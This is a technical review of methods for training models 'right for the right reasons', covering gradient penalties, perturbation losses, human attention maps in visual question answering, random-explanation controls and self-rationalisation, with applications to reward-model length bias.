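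Iris-Cancer is a table of 100 rows, each combining 30 measurements of a breast tumour with four measurements of an iris flower whose species corresponds to the diagnosis. Average accuracy was 92% when the test rows included the flower measurements and 81% when Ross and colleagues removed them. After training with those four columns masked, accuracy was almost the same with or without the flower measurements.

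The third task uses images of 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. Two rules therefore fit the labels equally well, and the network learned the corner rule from every random start. Masking the corners made it switch to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 masked examples, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included them. With weaker penalties or fewer masks, the network learned a mixture of the two rules.

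This task also shows that the content of the mask matters, although a random-explanation control would test this more directly. When the mask covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy when there were few examples. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, because three pixels can differ in 24 ways while four corners can match in only four.

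These results are about as good as they could be, but the researchers had planted the spurious features themselves, so the masks took no effort to make and contained no errors. For cases where nobody knows what to mark, Ross and colleagues tried an automatic version, which trains a network, masks the inputs with the largest gradients and trains again. One repetition was enough to restore baseline accuracy on Decoy MNIST. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most influential words changed from round to round and test accuracy was unstable. A person would still have to inspect the resulting networks and decide which one relies on the right evidence.

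### Flat at the training examples

A gradient describes a network only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. Suppose s is the shade of a patch in an image, from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Every positive training image has a white patch and every negative one a black patch. Consider a model that ignores the rest of the image and gives it the score

3s − s³

The score is 2 for a white patch and −2 for a black one, so the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 on every training image. The score's gradient with respect to s is 3 − 3s², which is zero at both s = 1 and s = −1. The "right reasons" penalty is therefore zero, even though the model uses only the patch and would get every image wrong if someone swapped the patches.

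A neural network can do this, but a linear model cannot, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A strong penalty may even push a network in this direction. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, reports that when a penalty on all input gradients far outweighed the ordinary loss in a two-dimensional problem, the trained networks had zero gradients in odd places, usually near the edge of the training data.

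### Skin lesions and leaves

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tested the gradient penalty on a naturally occurring spurious feature. In a widely used collection of skin photographs, about half of the benign lesions have a colourful patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger and colleagues located the patches with a program that divided each photograph into segments and selected those whose colour was far from that of typical Caucasian skin. They therefore supplied one rule for the whole dataset instead of marking thousands of patches individually.

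They also proposed their own penalty, CDEP. It splits the network's output scores into the part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and the rest, and penalises the first part. The table gives results on test images without patches. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 |
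| Labels only, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The gradient penalty made the network much worse. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches with a low learning rate and prevented a wide search over settings, so the comparison may be unfair to the penalty. CDEP improved F1, but leaving the patched images out of training gave more than half of that improvement. This can be done whenever a program can find the spurious feature and enough images lack it.

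They also added the word "text" to positive film-review sentences and "video" to negative ones. Accuracy on sentences without this signal was 57% after training on labels alone and 75% after training with CDEP.

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) found a shortcut in a real research problem, distinguishing healthy sugar-beet leaves from leaves they had infected with a fungus. The images recorded many more wavelengths than a colour photograph. A network reached 99% accuracy, which was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Maps of the regions that influenced its output showed that it was using the agar the leaf samples lay on.

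Schramowski and colleagues marked the background as irrelevant and applied the penalty to the network's last convolutional layer, where each value summarises a region of the image, instead of to single pixels. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 95%. To check whether the network still depended on the background, they replaced the background with a constant colour. With the average colour of the background, accuracy was 81% for the original network and 87% for the corrected one. With the average colour of the whole image, the figures were 50% and 82%. The correction helped in both tests, but the size of the gain, 6 points or 32, depended on an arbitrary choice of colour. On ordinary colour photographs, the penalty did not fully remove the reliance on the background.

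They also tried a method that needs no gradients, which adds copies of each training image with the marked region randomised and the label unchanged. On images of clothing with planted decoys, one copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. A simulated annotator that made no mistakes supplied the corrections.

### Changing the marked features

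Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that gradient penalties have the weakness shown in the patch example. They study a Gaussian process, a standard smooth regression model, with one relevant and one irrelevant input. They prove that the prediction can still drift as the irrelevant input changes, even if the gradient for that input is zero at every training point. The drift becomes small only if the model is very smooth overall. In a network, developers get that smoothness from strong weight decay, which also makes the output less sensitive to the real evidence. On the leaf images, a network trained with the gradient penalty relied on the leaf, but only on a small part of it.

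Their alternative is to change the marked inputs during training and require the right answer anyway. To the ordinary loss −log p_y(x) they add

α × max over ε of −log p_y(x + ε)

where ε alters only the marked inputs, each by at most κ. In the patch example, changing a white patch by 0.5 lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.88 to 0.80. A change of 1 lowers it to 0.5 and a change of 2 to 0.12. The new term therefore detects the shortcut that the gradient penalty missed, provided κ is large enough.

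Finding the worst change exactly is impractical for a large network. Heo and colleagues tried random noise, a step-by-step search for a harmful change, and a calculated upper bound on the harm, which works only for small networks. Random noise is a weak defence when many irrelevant inputs reveal the label. They illustrate this with a linear model that has D irrelevant inputs, each exactly equal to the target, and one relevant input that equals the target plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with random noise puts a weight of K/(K + D) on the relevant input. If K is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant input but only 0.09 with a hundred, because the model can average over the irrelevant inputs and cancel the noise added to them.

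The table shows their results, in per cent. The digits column gives average accuracy on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image. The other two columns give accuracy on the class or group where the network did worst.

| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.1 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
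| Search for the worst change | 67.6 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Search plus gradient penalty | 96.9 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The combination works well on the digits because its two parts have different weaknesses. The gradient penalty reduced sensitivity to both the decoy and the digit, while the perturbation methods kept the sensitivity to the digit but did not fully suppress the decoy. On the leaves, the search alone did slightly better than the combination, although Heo and colleagues write that combined methods beat their parts on every dataset.

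The result for skin lesions is less impressive than it looks in the table, because most of the gain for the worst group came from missing more cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms, and the networks improved only slightly at recognising cancer. Since no malignant lesion has a patch, a network that relies on patches leans towards calling any lesion without one malignant. The network trained only on labels classified 80% of malignant lesions correctly but only 56% of benign lesions without patches, while the combined method got 70% of both right. The average of the two accuracies, which measures how well a network separates lesions when no patch is there to help, was 67.8% with labels only, 65.2% with the gradient penalty and 70.0% with the combination.

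Heo and colleagues chose their settings for the decoy digits on validation images in which the decoy did not match the digit. A developer who has such images can already measure the shortcut and could add some of them to the training data.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient within a chosen distance of each training example, changing only the marked inputs. In the patch example, the gradient is zero at s = 1 but 2.25 at s = 0.5, so a distance of 0.5 is enough to expose the shortcut. If the gradient stayed below 0.1 all the way from black to white, swapping the patch could change the score by at most 0.2 instead of 4. They report an average accuracy gain of 6 points over earlier methods and say that masks on 20% of the training examples can be enough. Their largest model is the size of BERT, far smaller than a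 current reward model.

The tests have changed less than the methods. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) still adds coloured squares to photographs of animals, placing them where they do not cover the marked evidence.

### What can be marked

A mask works best when the spurious feature occupies its own part of the input. Rieger and colleagues tested two versions of the digit task. When the decoy was a grey patch in a corner, the gradient penalty gave 99% accuracy. When each digit had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted in testing, it gave 0.2%, the same as training on labels alone and well below the 10% expected from guessing. The pixels that carry the colour also carry the shape, so there is no separate region to mark. CDEP penalises the influence of single pixels, which show only colour, and leaves groups of pixels free to represent shape, but it still reached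 only 31%.

Masking a feature also does not stop a network from using other features that correlate with it. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, to predict who would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the network classified 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high risk. Hiding race from the network changed these figures only to 44% and 23%, because other columns, such as age, also differ between the groups. They lowered the rates to 39% and 20% by training the network to use race in combination with the other columns.

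A feature that cannot be located in the input may still be located in the network's internal representation. Ross used images of white squares in which the square's size correlated with the background's brightness. He first trained a separate network to represent size and brightness as separate numbers, then penalised gradients with respect to those numbers. This produced two classifiers, one that used only size and one that used only brightness. Hwang and colleagues' cube experiment similarly turned the stated reason into a direction in the model's representation. Both methods need a representation that already separates the relevant feature from the spurious one.

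*BiasFlow* (2026) also works without locations, using only a label that records whether each example has the spurious feature. Within each class, it compares the network's average representation of examples with the feature and examples without it, and penalises the squared distance between the two averages. The network may still use the feature even when the averages are equal. The comparison also requires examples of both kinds, so it cannot be made for malignant lesions in the skin dataset, none of which has a patch. Someone could label chatbot answers as long or short in the same way, but if the better answer in every training pair is the longer one, there are no short better answers to compare with the long ones.

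Annotators can't mark response length, because a reward model receives a response as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and no particular token makes it long. Marking every token would penalise the model for using the content. Annotators could mark padding or a flattering opening sentence, but the model might still favour length in responses that contain neither. The input gradient also doesn't measure sensitivity to length, because it describes the effect of changing the existing tokens slightly while their number stays the same. The penalty could remove the two-feature reward model's reliance on length only because length was a separate input there.

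## Experiments in which irrelevant explanations worked as well

Most of the experiments described so far compared a model trained with explanations to one trained without them, so they do not show whether the content of the explanations mattered. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a photograph, researchers tested two well-known methods with random explanations as a control and found that irrelevant explanations improved the results as much as relevant ones.

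### A test that reverses the common answers

Visual question answering models often guess from the question. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that models overwhelmingly answer "2" to questions beginning "how many" and "white" to those beginning "what color is", whatever the photograph shows. An ordinary test does not reveal that the models are relying on the opening words, which are a spurious feature.

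Agrawal and colleagues therefore re-divided an existing dataset to make a new test, VQA-CP. They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. Nearly all the words in the test questions also occur in training, so a model that relied on the photograph should do about as well as before. Every existing model they tried did much worse. The best model's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 36.3%, and that of a model given only the question fell from 43.0% to 16.0%.

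Because of this construction, an answer that is common in training for a given opening is almost always wrong in the test. A model can therefore gain accuracy by giving the common answers less often, without making better use of the photograph.

### Two methods based on human attention

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) used *human attention maps*, which record the parts of a photograph people need to see to answer a question about it. The maps came from an earlier study, in which people were given a blurred photograph and a question, and sharpened parts of the photograph until they could answer. The maps covered about 40,000 questions, or 6% of the dataset.

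Their base model, UpDn, uses an object detector to find regions of interest in the photograph and describes each region with a list of numbers. Their method, HINT, compares a human score and a network score for each region. The human score is high if the attention map is stronger inside the region than outside it. The network score is the sum of the gradients of the right answer's score with respect to the region's numbers. For every pair of regions that the two scores rank in opposite orders, the loss adds the gap between the two regions' network scores.

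Suppose three regions have human scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and network scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The network ranks the first region below both of the others, so the penalty is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7% and on the ordinary test from 62.9% to 63.4%. Applying HINT's ranking loss to the model's attention weights instead of its gradients had no effect on VQA-CP accuracy (39.4%). Selvaraju and colleagues attributed this to later layers, which can ignore a region even if it receives attention. They concluded that HINT makes a model rely on the same regions as people do.

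Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model can be sensitive to the right object and still answer wrongly. When asked what a man was eating, the UpDn model answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, even though the region that most influenced this answer was the banana in his hand. Their method has two losses. The first requires that at least one object from the human explanation influence the right answer as much as any other object. The second takes up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the right one and reduces their sensitivity to that object.

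This method reached 49.2% on VQA-CP with human attention maps and 49.5% with written explanations, whose nouns Wu and Mooney matched to detected objects. It still reached 48.5% when they used no human explanations and took the nouns from the question and answer instead. The baseline was 39.7%, so about nine tenths of the gain did not require human explanations. But the objects chosen this way were still mostly sensible, so this result did not show whether the choice of objects mattered.

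### Irrelevant and random maps

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They trained both methods with the human scores, then with irrelevant scores. They made the irrelevant scores by subtracting each human score from 1, so that the least important region became the most important. They also tried random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn in every epoch (one pass through the training examples). The table gives accuracy in per cent on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs.

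| Region scores | HINT, training | HINT, test | Wu and Mooney, training | Wu and Mooney, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

All the versions did about equally well on the test, with no statistically significant differences between them. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points in every case. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gains came from *regularisation*, meaning any change to training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The extra loss made the models forget some of the answer frequencies they had learned, which helps on VQA-CP because those frequencies are misleading there.

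Random maps can do this because of how HINT's loss is calculated. If the scores are redrawn every epoch, each pair of regions is in the wrong order about half the time, so the expected penalty is half the sum of the gaps between all pairs. In the example above, that is half of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4, whichever region contains the answer. Because no ranking matches such maps for long, the network can reduce the penalty only by becoming equally sensitive to all regions or less sensitive to everything, so the loss acts as a general restraint on the network.

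Shrestha and colleagues also built a regulariser that uses no explanations. It adds a loss that pushes the score of every answer, including the right one, towards zero. If this loss and the ordinary one have equal weight, their sum is smallest when the right answer scores 0.5 instead of 1. The regulariser reached 48.9% when applied to only 1% of the training examples, about as good as either method.

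Most of the improvement was on yes/no questions, for which the more common answer is "no" in training and "yes" in the test. UpDn got 41% of these questions right, which is worse than chance, while HINT got 65% with human maps and 67% with irrelevant ones. Accuracy on counting questions, which are hard to answer without the photograph, stayed between 11% and 14% for every version. On the ordinary dataset, where the training frequencies remain useful, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The small gain that Selvaraju and colleagues had reported on that dataset appeared only when fine-tuning used the whole training set as well as the questions with maps.

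The equal totals hide a difference between question types. For Wu and Mooney's method, accuracy on questions that were neither yes/no nor counting was 48.0% with human explanations and 45.1% with random ones, compared with 47.2% for UpDn. Random explanations offset this with higher accuracy on yes/no questions (74.7% against 70.3%). The content of the explanations may therefore have helped slightly on questions with many possible answers, or at least kept the training loss from reducing accuracy there. Human maps also moved HINT's sensitivity slightly in the intended direction, but the most influential region was among the three that mattered most to people for only 30% of its correct answers.

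The test was part of the problem. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) argues that researchers designed almost all the published methods evaluated on VQA-CP to score well on its particular test set. When the test answers run opposite to the training answers, anything that makes a model rely less on its training data will look like an improvement.

### A case where the content mattered

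Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted this criticism and looked for a method that would pass the control. Theirs adds four terms to the ordinary loss:

- Sufficiency: the model must still answer correctly when the unimportant regions are blanked out.
- Uncertainty: when only the unimportant regions remain, the model should spread its probability evenly over the answers.
- Invariance: the input-gradient penalty, applied to the unimportant regions.
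- Alignment: the gradients across regions should be proportional to the human scores.

They used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects. GQA has photographs with questions generated by a program, from which the relevant objects can also be computed. Only VQA-HAT uses attention maps from people. For each dataset, they made a shifted test set by grouping questions with the same opening words and splitting each group 80% to one side and 20% to the other. They chose between models using data that resembled the training set, to avoid tuning to the shifted test. The table shows percentage accuracy on the shifted tests.

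| Training of UpDn | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Labels, with random regions blanked out | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT's loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| Wu and Mooney's loss | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random explanations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS also improved accuracy on ordinary test questions by one to three points, which would not happen if it worked only by making the model stop using answer frequencies. With random explanations, it did worse than training on labels alone on all three datasets, so the content of the explanations clearly mattered. The two older losses gave little or no benefit, consistent with the results of Shrestha and colleagues.

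The size of the benefit from relevant explanations depends on the comparison. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS beat its random version by 10.5 points, but this exaggerates the benefit because random explanations did worse than labels alone. VisFIS beat labels alone by 7.0 points. Blanking out random regions, a regulariser that needs no explanations, could account for 2.3 of those, leaving 4.7. The equivalent figure for VQA-HAT, which uses human maps, is 1.9 points. The main CLEVR-XAI result may also be partly due to a favourable split of the data, since on three other splits VisFIS beat labels alone by only 2.4 to 3.4 points. With LXMERT, a stronger pretrained model, the gain was about one point.

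Ying and colleagues then gave random explanations to one term at a time. On CLEVR-XAI, accuracy dropped from 43.8% to 36.7% when the sufficiency term used them, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. Random explanations can make the sufficiency term blank out the regions that contain the answer, and the model must then produce it from the question alone, which is the shortcut. Accuracy did not drop when the invariance term used random explanations (44.2%), so whatever this gradient penalty contributed to the combination did not depend on marking the right regions.

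An accurate explanation can also fail because the model's input lacks the relevant information. UpDn receives a detector's description of each image region, which may omit what the question is about. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that such mismatches are frequent and that visual grounding methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for them. The negative results may therefore be partly due to poor image features.

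### Better saliency and better generalisation

Instead of running a control, a developer might check that a model uses the right parts of an input by inspecting a saliency map, which shows the parts that most influence the output. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether models whose saliency falls more on the right parts also generalise better.

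Viviano and colleagues' first medical task was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other, so a network that relied on the source of an image would make errors in testing. Networks trained on such data often rely on the patient's shoulder, so they applied the same circular mask to every image to exclude its edges. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the spurious feature was whether the X-ray passed through the patient from the front or the back. For this task, the masks were boxes around the signs of disease.

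They compared several ways of using the masks. One shuffled the pixels outside the mask during training. Another, ActDiff, penalised differences between the network's internal representations of the full image and the shuffled one. GradMask and Ross and colleagues' method both penalised gradients outside the mask. To measure how closely saliency matched the mask, they selected as many of the most influential pixels as the mask contained, then divided the area shared by these pixels and the mask by the total area the two covered. The table gives this overlap, based on input gradients, and the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance.

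| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but shuffling gave the highest AUC without improving overlap. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap there but did no better than guessing. In a third, synthetic task, the network had to count crosses, and the position of a box also revealed the answer. Across all the trained networks, AUC and overlap were clearly correlated in the synthetic task but not in the two medical tasks.

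Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask and still respond to similar patterns outside it, and that a shortcut can also lie within the mask. They caution that their samples were small and the shifts were large. They also did not try random masks, so their results do not show how much the gains depended on accurate masks.

The saliency map may itself be misleading. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, a model was more likely to be right when its map matched the human one, but only if the map was faithful, meaning that blanking out or keeping the regions it marked had the expected effect on the output. They also found that ordinary test accuracy predicted accuracy on shifted questions, with a correlation of 0.86, and that adding measures of correct reasoning did not improve the prediction.

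### The control for critiques

If irrelevant explanations produce the same gain as real ones, the gain does not show that the content of the explanations mattered. The VisFIS results show that experiments also need a run without explanations, preferably with a generic regulariser, because irrelevant explanations can harm the model and make the real ones look better than they are.

In some experiments, irrelevant written explanations worked less well than relevant ones. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) found that models trained to write shuffled explanations for sentence pairs were less robust than models trained to write the originals, except on HANS, the test set built to defeat common shortcuts. The closest result for preference data is in *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024), which reports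 that irrelevant rationales hampered learning. But irrelevant rationales could do harm even if relevant ones did not reduce reliance on length or flattery.

The simplest control for critiques is to shuffle them between pairs. Each pair of responses keeps its preference label but receives a critique written for another pair, so the amount of text and the critics' style stay the same. The swaps should be between pairs with the same winner, A or B, because otherwise many critiques will contradict the labels, and that alone will make the control do badly. Shuffling will change little if most critiques are as vague as "A is clearer and more accurate", which fits almost any pair that A won. A null result would then mean that the critiques had little specific content.

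A stricter control uses critiques that are as long as the real ones but cite the wrong flaw. Suppose B lost because it gave the wrong date for a treaty. The control critique would cover the same two responses and reach the same verdict, but cite B's tone instead, so that only the reason differs. The substitute reason must not be the spurious feature under study. If that feature were length, for example, a control critique that praised A for its length would teach the shortcut and make the real critiques look good by comparison.

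Researchers could then compare the models on counterfactual pairs. In the earlier two-feature example, a reward model with weights (1, 1) picked the longer of two equally good responses 73% of the time, and the annotators did so 62% of the time. If real critiques lowered the model's rate to 66% and shuffled ones lowered it to 67%, only one point of the seven-point drop would depend on the critiques' content.

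Even a fall to 62% could be misleading, because it can also come from halving every score. The halved model has weights of (0.5, 0.5) and picks the longer response 62% of the time, but it ranks all responses exactly as before, and training a policy on it with twice the optimisation strength would give the same policy as before. The halving would show up on the ordinary training pairs, where the probability the model gives to the preferred response falls from 0.88 to 0.73, much as training accuracy fell in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments.

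## Written explanations as text to be predicted

When the answer depends on how parts of an input relate, highlights and masks are of limited use because they only mark the parts, whereas a written explanation can describe the relation. For the premise "A couple play in the tide with their young son" and the hypothesis "The family is sitting down for dinner", the annotator chose "contradiction" and explained that the family cannot be doing both at once. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how Camburu collected about 570,000 such explanations for e-SNLI to find out whether models improve when they learn from explanations as well as labels.

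The simplest way to use written explanations is *self-rationalisation*, which means fine-tuning a language model to output the label and the explanation as one piece of text. Nobody has to turn the explanation into a mask or know which features are spurious. Training a reward model to write critiques works much the same way.

### Before or after the label

A language model learns by raising the probability of each word in the target text, given everything before it. If x is the input, y the label and e the explanation, training minimises one of two losses, depending on the order:

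Label first: −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x, y)

Explanation first: −log p(e | x) − log p(y | x, e)

When the label comes first, its loss term is the same as in training on labels alone. Predicting the explanation can affect the label only by changing weights that the model also uses to predict the label. When the explanation comes first, the model conditions on its own explanation when it predicts the label. Hase and Bansal (2021) note in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* that human explanations for sentence pairs and questions tend to reveal the label. The label is then almost trivial to predict, and the model in effect chooses it while writing the explanation.

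When a model is trained to predict explanations as well as labels, a shortcut is enough only if it predicts both. Suppose a model has to judge factual claims, and in training all the true claims are long and all the false ones short. Each false claim contains one of four equally common errors, and its explanation names the error. A model that relies on length can get every label right, but it can't tell which error the explanation will name. At best it gives each error a probability of 1/4, which leaves a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, per false claim. A model that uses the content of the claim can reduce this loss to zero. But if every explanation for a false claim were simply "This is not true", length would predict the explanations as well as the labels, and training on them would not push the model to use the content.

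### Shortcuts already in the data

Alexis Ross, Matthew Peters and Ana Marasović tested the label-first order in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They fine-tuned smaller and larger versions of T5, BART and GPT-2, six models with 140 to 774 million parameters, on 1,000 to 100,000 pairs from e-SNLI. Each pair appeared twice in training, once with only the label and once with the explanation too, because the models did worse when they saw only the longer version. They averaged every result over five random seeds.

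The researchers looked for spurious features already in the data by listing words that occurred with one label more often than chance would explain, and found 3,496. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" were associated with contradiction, and "outdoors" with entailment. A test pair counted as hard if it contained such features but didn't have the label they usually accompany. The other tests were HANS, the human-edited pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, and a set of pairs that a classifier gets wrong if it sees only the hypothesis.

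The table shows the results for BART-large with 1,000 training pairs. The first column of figures is accuracy in per cent, and the other two are changes from it.

| Test | Labels only | With explanations | With shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 84.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Human-edited pairs | 71.2 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Hypothesis alone misleads | 73.7 | +1.6 | −1.8 |
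| Hard pairs | 73.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |

These gains are small. With only 333 hard pairs, two points amount to about seven pairs. Real explanations beat shuffled ones by 4.6 points on hard pairs, but more than half of this difference arose because shuffling hurt performance. HANS is not very informative at this size, because the models performed at chance with or without explanations.

With more training data, the benefit shrank and often reversed. Every BART and GPT-2 model except BART-large did worse with explanations on the hard pairs and on the pairs where the hypothesis alone misleads. Both T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations at every training size, but T5-large's performance gap between easy and hard pairs narrowed with 5,000 or more training pairs. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more from explanations or lost less.

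Ross, Peters and Marasović also tested explanations on multiple-choice questions that require common sense. A question counted as hard if a wrong option contained a word, such as "fountain", that had usually appeared in the right option during training. Even with 1,000 training questions, most changes from adding explanations were within statistical error on the hard questions. With all 7,598 training questions, explanations tended to hurt the smaller models and both T5 models. This dataset had only 43 spurious features, so explanations had less to correct.

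The measured effect of explanations also depends on the test. Across all models and training sizes, their effect on HANS correlated at only 0.27 with their effect on human-edited pairs, so an improvement on one is weak evidence of an improvement on the other.

### Planted cues

The best-known positive result comes from *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023), which put the explanation before the label and planted the spurious feature deliberately. From each of four datasets, the researchers selected 500 positive examples that all had a chosen feature and 500 negative examples that all lacked it. For the length cue, every positive example was longer than the median and no negative one was. For the hidden cluster cue, a program divided the texts into two groups that people could not easily tell apart by reading. The test examples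 had no such pattern. The table gives percentage accuracy for the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters); chance is 50%.

| Task | No cue, labels | No cue, explanations | Length, labels | Length, explanations | Cluster, labels | Cluster, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false claims | 84.2 | 85.0 | 60.4 | 80.2 | 69.2 | 78.6 |
| Sentence pairs | 91.6 | 89.2 | 69.8 | 76.2 | 70.6 | 89.2 |
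| Which sentence makes sense | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 85.6 | 89.8 |
| Offensive posts | 79.0 | 75.0 | 50.4 | 53.4 | 70.6 | 71.8 |

The other two cues were whether the first verb was in the present tense and whether the first noun was plural. Across all four tasks and four cues, accuracy averaged 75.2% for models trained on labels only and 81.5% for models trained with explanations. Explanations helped most where the model trained on labels only had relied heavily on the cue. Length remained the most damaging cue even with explanations. Accuracy averaged 74.8% for length and 82–84% for the other three cues.

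Two of the paper's tables give different accuracies for the labels-only model on sentence pairs with the present-tense cue, 76.0% and 85.8%, so differences of a few points mean little here. In the random-explanation control, each example received an explanation written for another example with the same label. On claims and sentence pairs, these irrelevant explanations raised average accuracy by 2.9 points, while real ones raised it by 10.3. The content of the explanations therefore accounted for most of the gain, but 2.9 points is so small a difference that it is unclear whether irrelevant explanations helped at all.

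Ludan and colleagues also measured the correlation between a model's predictions and the cue. For claims, it averaged 0.25 with real explanations and 0.12 with irrelevant ones. The lower average is weak evidence in favour of irrelevant explanations, because it combines two clearly positive values with one of −0.43. The average of the absolute values is 0.40.

Irrelevant explanations reduced accuracy in Ross, Peters and Marasović's experiment but not in this one. One possible reason is that Ludan and colleagues exchanged explanations only between examples with the same label. The description of the earlier experiment includes no such restriction, so some shuffled explanations may have contradicted the labels of the examples they were paired with.

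Explanations written by GPT-3 also improved accuracy, though less than human-written ones. GPT-3 generated a full set from ten human examples, with access to the correct labels. Training on this set raised accuracy by 8.3 points on claims and 10.1 on sentence pairs, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for the human explanations.

A few labelled examples without the cue also worked surprisingly well. When Ludan and colleagues put ten such sentence pairs in the prompt for the models trained on labels alone, average accuracy on sentence pairs rose from 71.4% to 79.8%, compared with 84.4% for training on a thousand explanations. For the length cue, the ten examples did slightly better than the thousand explanations (78.4% against 76.2%). Adding explanations to the ten examples made them less effective.

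### Model size and explanation order

In Ludan and colleagues' tables, the gain from explanations grows with model size only up to 13 billion parameters, although they conclude that larger models benefit more. Averaged over the four cues, GPT-3 gained 1.8 points with 2.7 billion parameters, 5.1 with 6.7 billion, 8.4 with 13 billion and 6.3 with 175 billion. The loss from explanations when there was no cue changed more with size, falling from 13.2 points for the smallest of these models to 1.8 for the largest.

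Explanations severely reduced the accuracy of still smaller models. On sentence pairs without a cue, BART-base fell from 85.6% to 46.2%, which is below chance. Ross, Peters and Marasović trained the same model on the same number of pairs but put the label before the explanation, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points. The order is a plausible cause, since a small model that writes a poor explanation first must then base its label on it. But the label-first experiment also kept a copy of each example without the explanation and allowed up to 50 passes through the data instead of four, and these changes could also account for the difference.

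These models are old, and even the largest GPT-3 is far less capable than current language models. The trend with size suggests that today's models would lose little by writing explanations first, but they may not gain more robustness than the older models did, because that gain stopped growing at 13 billion parameters.

### Why more data had opposite effects

In Ross, Peters and Marasović's experiment, explanations became less useful as the training set grew. Ludan and colleagues found the reverse. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 4,000 examples for sentence pairs with the hidden-cluster cue, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 58.8% with labels alone and rose from 79.8% to 87.6% with explanations.

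This is probably because a perfect planted cue has no exceptions, so extra labels provide no evidence against it. Natural spurious features have exceptions, such as hypotheses that contain "nobody" but are not contradictions. A larger training set contains more of these exceptions, so the labels alone gradually correct the model.

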